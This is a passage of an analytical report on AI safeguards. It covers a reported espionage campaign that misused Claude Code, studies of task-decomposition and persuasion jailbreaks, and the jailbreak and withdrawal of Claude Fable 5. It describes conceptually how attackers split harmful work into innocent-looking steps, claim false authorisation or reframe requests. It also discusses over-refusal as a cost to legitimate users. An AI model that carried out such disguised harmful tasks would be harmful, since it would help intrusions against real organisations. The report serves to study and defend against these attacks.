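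A flat refusal withholds dangerous details from users whether their stories are true or invented. But it may also end the only conversation someone in crisis is having about it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Refusal also denies help to abuse survivors who need to know whether a partner is monitoring their phone.

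Supportive redirection also withholds the details, but it acknowledges the person's feelings and directs them to help. ChatGPT refers users to the 988 crisis line in the US and to Samaritans in the UK. Pi and the free version of ChatGPT responded this way throughout the Northeastern tests. This is the strongest default for self-harm because it may greatly help a person in danger without giving anything to someone who is pretending. But it can replace an answer the user needed, as Miao and colleagues saw with harmless requests. A survivor who asks how to secure an account, for example, needs technical advice as well as sympathy.

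A limited answer provides only the safe part of what the user asked for. OpenAI trains its newer models to do this with a method called safe completions, which may produce a general answer where details would be dangerous. For stalking, a chatbot could explain how to check one's own devices and where to find a specialist, but decline to explain how to monitor someone else's devices. Safe and unsafe help aren't always easy to separate. Prakash and colleagues note that parental-control apps and spyware have similar capabilities, but differ in consent and in who holds power over whom. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* therefore recommends considering who controls the device or account, and whether a change could put the user in danger.

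Users can also follow up on a limited answer, and the Northeastern scripts used this to request a little more each time. Gemini gave an overview and then refused to go further, which Schoene and Canca counted as a failure of the self-harm safeguards. The same overview might be a reasonable answer for a student with no history of distress, but this user had begun by disclosing an intention to self-harm.

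## A hacking campaign divided into ordinary-looking tasks

The chatbots in the Northeastern tests could read the whole conversation, including the user's opening disclosure. In 2025, hackers misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while giving it much less context. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs and sent them to Claude separately, so that each one looked like routine security work.

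The main account of the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

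Claude Code can run programs and act on the results. Anthropic estimates that it did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In its shorter summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, one to four hours of work by Claude required two to ten minutes of human attention. The operators also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

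The operators divided the campaign into separate tasks and falsely claimed to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm that was testing defences. Companies hire specialists to attack their own systems, so the claim gave each task an innocent explanation. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused, or whether either technique would have worked alone.

It seems unlikely that Claude saw only routine steps, because it sorted stolen data by intelligence value and documented the progress of the whole attack. At that stage, the claim that the work was authorised testing may have mattered more than splitting it into small tasks.

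### Why each step can look harmless

Suppose a burglar asks one neighbour when the family next door leaves for its holiday, another whether the dog is going too, and a third who collects the post. Friends of the family ask the same questions, so each neighbour has good reason to answer. From the three answers, the burglar learns when the house will be empty. Each neighbour hears only one question, and might have become suspicious if the same stranger had asked all three.

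Making a model more cautious about each question would do little to solve the problem. Scanning a network for weaknesses, for example, is everyday work for the people who defend it, so a model that always refused to help with it would turn away many legitimate users.

### Dividing a task between two models

A model can contribute to a harmful result without giving any forbidden help. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tried to produce working programs with deliberate security flaws. They asked a capable model to write a secure program, without mentioning the flaw, and then asked a weaker model to add the flaw. This succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks with Claude 3 Opus as the capable model and Llama 2 70B as the weaker one. When they asked each model alone for the flawed program in a single request, Opus succeeded on none of the tasks and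 Llama on 2%.

Dividing the task but giving every part to the same model barely helped. Llama's success rate rose to 3.3%, Opus's stayed at zero, and that of another model, Mistral 7B, fell from 24% to 17%. The gain came from combining a more capable model with one that complied more readily. Opus wrote only secure code, so this was not a jailbreak of Opus, and stronger refusal training would not have stopped it.

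Claude 3 Opus helped create the tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw. Security experts might have reached different percentages, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points.

### Dividing a task for one agent

Two years later, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether a single agent would carry out all the steps. The researchers wrote 253 harmful tasks for a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories and a messaging system. The tasks included stealing data and falsifying financial records. A language model divided each task into an average of six steps, which the agent received one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation after each step, as if the requests came from different accounts, but kept any changes to files and databases.

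The team tested seven agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The table shows Qwen3-Coder separately because it refused far fewer of the undivided tasks than the others.

| | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, six agents | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Full success, six agents | 2.8% at most | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Refusals, Qwen3-Coder | 23.8% | 1.8% |
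| Full success, Qwen3-Coder | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Extra tries can't explain this increase. Someone who repeats a request needs only one success, whereas a divided task fails if any necessary step fails. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of completing them all is

s^n.

With six steps, a completion rate of 68.3% requires each step to succeed about 94% of the time. Kothamasu and colleagues counted a task as refused if the agent declined any one of its steps, so on the same assumptions, the six agents refused only about 1% to 3% of individual steps. Divided tasks usually failed because the agent made an error in carrying them out.

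The grading is stronger than in most jailbreak studies. About three-quarters of the checks used fixed rules to look for a concrete result, such as a new row in a database, so a convincing but useless reply would not pass them. However, the workplace was simulated, and the team ran the larger models only once. The model that divided the tasks also had instructions to omit revealing details from each step. The results therefore measure the combined effect of division and concealment, compared only with a plain request for the whole task.

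### Comparison with other jailbreaks

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also compared task decomposition with four other jailbreaks, including PAIR and Crescendo. The comparison used 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that well-guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong. In the decomposition attack, a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking parts, put them to a stronger model and combined the answers. Each attack could call the stronger model up to 12 times per question, which prevents the large differences in the number of attempts that distort many comparisons.

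The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column gives results for the team's improved decomposition, in which they trained the weak model to divide questions better.

| Model | Plain request | Best of four other jailbreaks | Task decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
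| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Decomposition clearly beat the other jailbreaks on GPT-5 and o3. It did slightly better on GPT-4o, about equally well on the two Claude models, and worse on the remaining two models. Its advantage was largest on GPT-5, which resisted the other jailbreaks best. The results suggest that dividing a task can still work when other jailbreaks mostly fail, but they don't show that it generally works better.

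Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the gain over a plain request, because a refusal scores nothing and a guess is sometimes right. If each question had four options, a model that stopped refusing and guessed every time would score 25%. GPT-5's gain over guessing would then be about 26 points, compared with 49 over the plain request. The team also based its answer key on agreement among three AI models, which can make the same mistake.

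Dividing questions also lowered accuracy when the stronger model would have answered them directly, so the method helps an attacker mainly when that model would refuse.

Brown and colleagues also measured how well the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 could recognise the individual messages. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful message above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak messages and 0.60 on the parts of divided questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Checking a user's whole history helped further, though attackers could weaken that check by adding harmless messages.

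### When the model can see the earlier steps

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, found that working through a task in stages within one conversation usually made models less compliant. They tested eight models on 75 real questions from an online security forum, divided equally into harmless, ambiguous and high-risk requests. The models complied with 74.2% of the questions when asked directly, but with only 57.2% of requests for another version after a conversation that moved from an explanation to a limited demonstration.

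Compliance fell on six of the eight models and rose on two, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell even for harmless questions, from 199 of 200 cases to 180. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that still complied. This fits the idea that the models were reacting to the accumulated context, but doesn't prove it.

The conversation also contained the original request, which a real attacker would probably leave out. The study is therefore not a direct test of an attack, but it supports the view that hiding the other steps matters more than dividing the task. Separate sessions may also help an attacker by keeping earlier refusals out of the conversation. In a related test, Yang and colleagues placed invented refusals before ambiguous requests, and compliance fell from 75.3% to 57.8%.

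### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little evidence about the espionage campaign. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the tools or computers that attackers used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that other organisations need these traces to check whether the same campaign affected them.

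Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. Sharing them may have helped the partners protect themselves, but it didn't let outsiders verify Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had intervened.

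Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack, a technology publication, quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released open models, so it also had an interest in that debate. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution to China "unfounded speculation", and independent agencies had not confirmed it when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, but said he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

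The most important dispute about the attack is how autonomous it was. Anthropic's summary described a cyberattack "without substantial human intervention", but Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude and that this was the hardest part. A person also had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude could test them. The 80% to 90% figure refers to tactical work, so it probably leaves out much of the effort of building the software. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, which suggests a large saving in labour even if the attack was far from automatic.

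Anthropic also corrected the attack speed given in its summary. The original figure was thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic changed it to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. An account by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, still gives the original figure.

### Incidents without a count of failures

The handful of intrusions among 30 targets does not show how often the jailbreak worked. Claude could have given the operators all the help they wanted and still failed to break into a well-defended company. It could also have refused many tasks before the operators found wording that worked. Anthropic has not published how often Claude refused, and nobody knows how many similar groups gave up or escaped notice.

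In the campaign, people with a real objective got useful help from a product with its safeguards in place, and they broke into real organisations' systems before Anthropic stopped them. Laboratory studies can't establish that, but they can count failures and compare how the same model handles a task given whole and in parts. Kothamasu and colleagues' experiment is therefore much better evidence that decomposition itself weakens safeguards, though the campaign better supports the claim that attackers find it worth using.

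The incidents a developer detects may also be unusual. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-backed group seeking secrecy would probably have used its own model, and speculated that this group wanted attention. Anthropic could not have detected an attack run on a private model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) answers some of the earlier criticism by including indicators of compromise for several operations. According to the company, the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state-backed groups to individuals, although people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. A person directed every step of some of the most serious intrusions, so more autonomous operations were not necessarily more harmful.

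Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it acknowledges that they are not typical of misuse. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company still gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects.

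## The withdrawal and repair of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, by asking it to do an ordinary programming job. They didn't need an elaborate disguise like that of the espionage campaign's operators, who had divided their work into pieces and lied about who they were. The US government responded with an export-control order, and Anthropic shut the model off for every user for more than two weeks.

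### From release to withdrawal

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, with safety classifiers intended to block access to the most dangerous abilities. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

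| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have found a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic takes them offline by about 10 p.m. Eastern time |
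| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 in its own products, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow |

The order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models running. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that the shutdown was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

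Customers lost access to Fable 5 because of the government order rather than an attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak of the model that led to a harmful result. This matters for fallback planning because a company with a product built on Fable 5 could have blocked every jailbreak attempt by its own users and still lost the model that evening.

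### Repairing a flaw means finding it

The most detailed public description of Amazon's findings comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic describes the technique in much the same way, as asking the model to read a program's source code and fix any flaws.

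This was the mildest form of indirect jailbreak. The researchers presented the search for flaws as maintenance, without mentioning the rules, telling a story or concealing another step. The comparison with a plain request is unusually direct, because they used the same code for both. But neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says how many times the researchers tried each request, so the public accounts show that changing the task could work, but not how often it did. According to SC Media, Anthropic announced before the release that the safeguards had blocked 100% of offensive tasks in tests that included no specific attempts to evade them. Amazon's result shows that such a figure is a poor guide to how safeguards handle requests in another form.

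A programmer or a model must locate a flaw to repair it, and anyone who compares the original code with the repaired version can see where the flaw was. The usual test of a repair reveals more, because it is a short program that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. Security workers call this program a proof of concept, and an attacker can use it as the starting point for a working attack. People familiar with the matter told Axios that Amazon's concern centred on Fable's ability to write such programs (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

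After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Anthropic considers repairing simple or already identified flaws benign. It classes finding flaws as "low-risk dual use", meaning that it helps defenders more than attackers, if other widely available models can also find them, and as high-risk if they can't. Writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, is also high-risk. A request to repair a file could fall into any of these groups, depending on what is wrong with the code. An honest user may not know that in advance, and a classifier can't tell from the wording of the request.

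### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the administration's fullest public case. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports him saying that the jailbreak had breached the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Sacks also argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a way of operating Mythos as minor.

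Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were few, simple and previously known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

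These tests are good evidence that Amazon's particular results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the same request might produce with harder code. Researchers can easily check a model's answers against known and planted flaws, but Mythos had alarmed governments because it could find flaws that experts had missed for decades. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It doesn't describe testing the technique on code whose flaws only Mythos can find, which would best address the government's fear.

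The administration's view of other models fits this reading. An official said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government did not consider those models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. Officials worried about all the capabilities behind the safeguards had little reason to be reassured that weaker models could match one demonstration.

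Anthropic's description of the technique as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also a little generous, because Anthropic itself lists exploit development as high-risk. This demonstration is a mild example, though, since Haiku 4.5 can reproduce it.

Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had warned at the release that such safeguards were probably impossible for any developer, and many AI security experts agree. Sacks made a smaller demand in public, saying that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. The controls ended after Anthropic made a limited repair of this kind.

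The two sides still disagree about the hours before the order. IAPP reports that officials said they spent much of Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and that one told Politico the controls were "a last resort". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first declined to act, while a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

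The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The severity of the response is therefore not a good indication of how serious the jailbreak was.

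### Amazon and the outside experts

Amazon was an awkward source for the complaint because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, and that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all the leading models were a concern, not only Anthropic's. Axios describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share its report and at least five other companies also called. Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or because the White House asked. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

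Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. They acknowledged that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but said the models were "not uniquely good at these tasks", as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. They also feared that developers would remove abilities that defenders use every day.

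Moussouris wrote that colleagues who signed the letter had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders thought about the policy than of what Amazon found. Moussouris had read the report and considered the behaviour exactly what a model should do for defenders. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as the reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, though Moussouris told The Atlantic that the company was not paying for the review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

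Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground". That objection would hold even if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the administration believed.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on where it had set the classifiers' boundary. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request needs more disguise to get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin.

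Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1 according to how dangerous it looks. A harmful request scores 0.8, and rewording it lowers the score to 0.4. If the classifier blocks everything above 0.5, the reworded request gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 widens the margin enough to block the reworded request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

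For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model. It expected to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available without waiting for more precise classifiers. The margin also underlies its distinction between three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request lies within the safety margin and is very unlikely to do harm.
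- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous help.

Anthropic put Amazon's technique, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30, in the minor category. Anthropic, the US and UK governments and private organisations had tested the model for thousands of hours before its release. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

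The distinction is useful because a single count of "jailbreaks" would treat a harmless coding answer the same as a method that gets the model to help with whole attacks. But Anthropic decides where the margin ends and dangerous help begins, and it has a commercial interest in calling a jailbreak minor. A single demonstration also can't establish how widely a technique works. Amazon's technique is minor if it works only for flaws that other models can find, but it would be a narrow harmful jailbreak if it also worked for flaws that they can't. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

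### The new classifier and its cost

To block the jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier detects such a request, it stops Fable 5 from answering, notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that this blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Center agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

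The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the model can still find the same flaws and that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about undiscovered ones. Even the known technique might eventually get through if an attacker kept repeating it, although Anthropic's monitoring would have many blocked requests to detect.

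Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can also find the flaws in Amazon's report, so a user who resubmitted that code and was rerouted to this weaker model could still get much the same information. Rerouting therefore improves security mainly when the code contains a flaw that Fable 5 could find and Opus 4.8 could not, and Anthropic's published comparison does not include these harder cases.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the repair hinders ordinary programmers. Moussouris had predicted before the repair that any attempt to remove the behaviour would weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Most organisations can't avoid the problem by switching to the less restricted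 Mythos, because they will never qualify for it.

Anthropic hasn't published the new classifier's false positive rate, so it's unclear how many harmless requests it blocks. But even an accurate classifier can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones when attackers are rare. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier blocks 99% of those requests and 1% of the others. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one.

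Fortune (2026) reported on June 9 that, according to Anthropic, at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on the model's own responses. Up to 5% of sessions therefore had at least one rerouted request, and the new classifier later added more. The 95% figure is the only one published from around the release, and it includes people who never asked about code, so the share of rerouted sessions was probably higher among programmers.

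Anthropic has since reduced the number of false positives, starting with biology, where it had blocked almost all questions at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests rerouted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests involving professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

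Changes to the cybersecurity safeguards followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 produced at launch. The July repair had raised the number above the launch level, so the drop since July must be even larger. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber abilities, and the model's classifiers trigger more readily than those on the less capable Opus 5.

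## How current models fare in independent tests

Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but an outside test suggests that persuasion also works on it more often. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, from fraud to malware. The first results appeared in June 2026, and Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later.

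### Persuasion and overt methods on the same models

Franco's study comes closest to comparing overt and indirect jailbreaks on current models. Its six overt methods mostly encoded the request or split up its text, but also included role play in the style of "Do Anything Now" and a request for an encyclopedia article. The persuasion method rewrote the request once, for example with an appeal to authority, and didn't adapt to the reply. Franco also used PAIR and a related method, TAP, in which an attacking model writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and develops them.

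A scoring model flagged the apparent jailbreaks. Five models from different companies then rated each reply, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful.

| Method | Most messages in one attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt methods | 1 | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 1 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (some categories only) | 96 | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
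| TAP | 36 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often per attempt as the overt methods on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5. The overt methods had six attempts at each request and persuasion had one. Even so, persuasion unlocked 3.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5, while the overt methods unlocked at most 1.0% and 0.2%. Those maximums assume that every overt success involved a different request.

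The study gives no success rate for plain requests, so it can't show how much persuasion added to simply asking.

Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, but Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates by a similar factor, whereas TAP's success rate did not double. But better writing may help persuasion more, because persuasion gets only one try while TAP can discard weak drafts. The new attacker could therefore explain part of the increase. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, a test that would settle the question.

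The models also differed in how often they replied. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of the persuasion and TAP attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that received a reply, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 9.7% on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion's success rates remained far apart, at 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5% in the same order. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion. But these rates cover different requests for each model, and the ones Fable 5 answered were probably milder. An empty reply is also a failure for the attacker, so the success rates across all attempts better reflect the protection each model offered.

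The choice of judges affected the models' ranking. Of the judges, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the apparent successes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Opus 4.8 was the weakest model when one judge's vote was enough to count a jailbreak, and Fable 5.1 was when three or more votes were needed. Fable 5 did best under every rule.

### The price of a reusable jailbreak

The nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much it costs to find a jailbreak that works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. The techniques included role play, false authority, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. The team combined them at random to make 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together 500 more.

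The team had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It tried every jailbreak on eight requests per domain, then retested the most successful on 24 and finally on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

The team also sent each plain request ten times. The table shows how many requests succeeded at least once, followed by the jailbreak results.

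| Model | Plain requests | Universal, of 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal, of 500 expert jailbreaks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on plain requests, but nearly half of the expert's jailbreaks were universal on Gemini and none were universal on GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's refusals of plain requests are therefore a poor guide to its resistance to jailbreaks. The results don't show whether the indirect techniques did better than the overt ones, because most of the jailbreaks combined several techniques and the public report leaves out the names of the most effective ones.

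The costs of $58 and $278 are averages over a long search. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests jailbreaks one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably in a chosen domain. Outside biology, this was $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, claims that $58 was enough to obtain harmful information from Grok in every domain. This claim is broader than the findings in the technical report. The report requires a universal jailbreak to work in only one domain, and it found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

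The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If a random combination has probability p of being universal, the chance that 1,000 combinations all fail is

(1 − p)^1000,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 such combinations would work, and it converted that rate into a cost. The bound doesn't apply to attackers who adapt to a model's replies, because the team left out methods such as PAIR and TAP.

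Grading errors could also hide some universal jailbreaks. A reply counted as a success only if all three automated scores marked it as one. When people checked 600 replies, this procedure had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology, it missed a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. They can't be perfectly even, because the team found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of any on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The missed successes are unlikely to explain the large differences between models in the other domains.

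### Refusals by the model and by the service

A developer's service can reject a request before the model starts to answer. FAR.AI recorded how often this happened to the plain requests.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% to 3% | 81% to 100% | 3% to 20% | 6% to 11% | 81% to 94% |
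| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% to 3% | 97% to 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 81% to 83% | 3% to 8% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover two sets of requests, one highly technical and the other more openly harmful. The service blocked every request to Fable 5, so these results don't measure the model's own refusal training. Almost all the chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol reached the model, which refused them itself.

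Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Gemini or Grok, whose services also blocked more plain requests in biology than in any other domain. Filtering may be why the search failed, although the grading errors complicate the comparison. Partial filtering wasn't enough in chemistry. Grok's service blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to break, as estimated for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak.

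Some of the empty replies in Franco's study may also have come from the service's filters rather than the model. If so, part of Fable 5's advantage over Fable 5.1 came from its filters, which Anthropic had made unusually strict.

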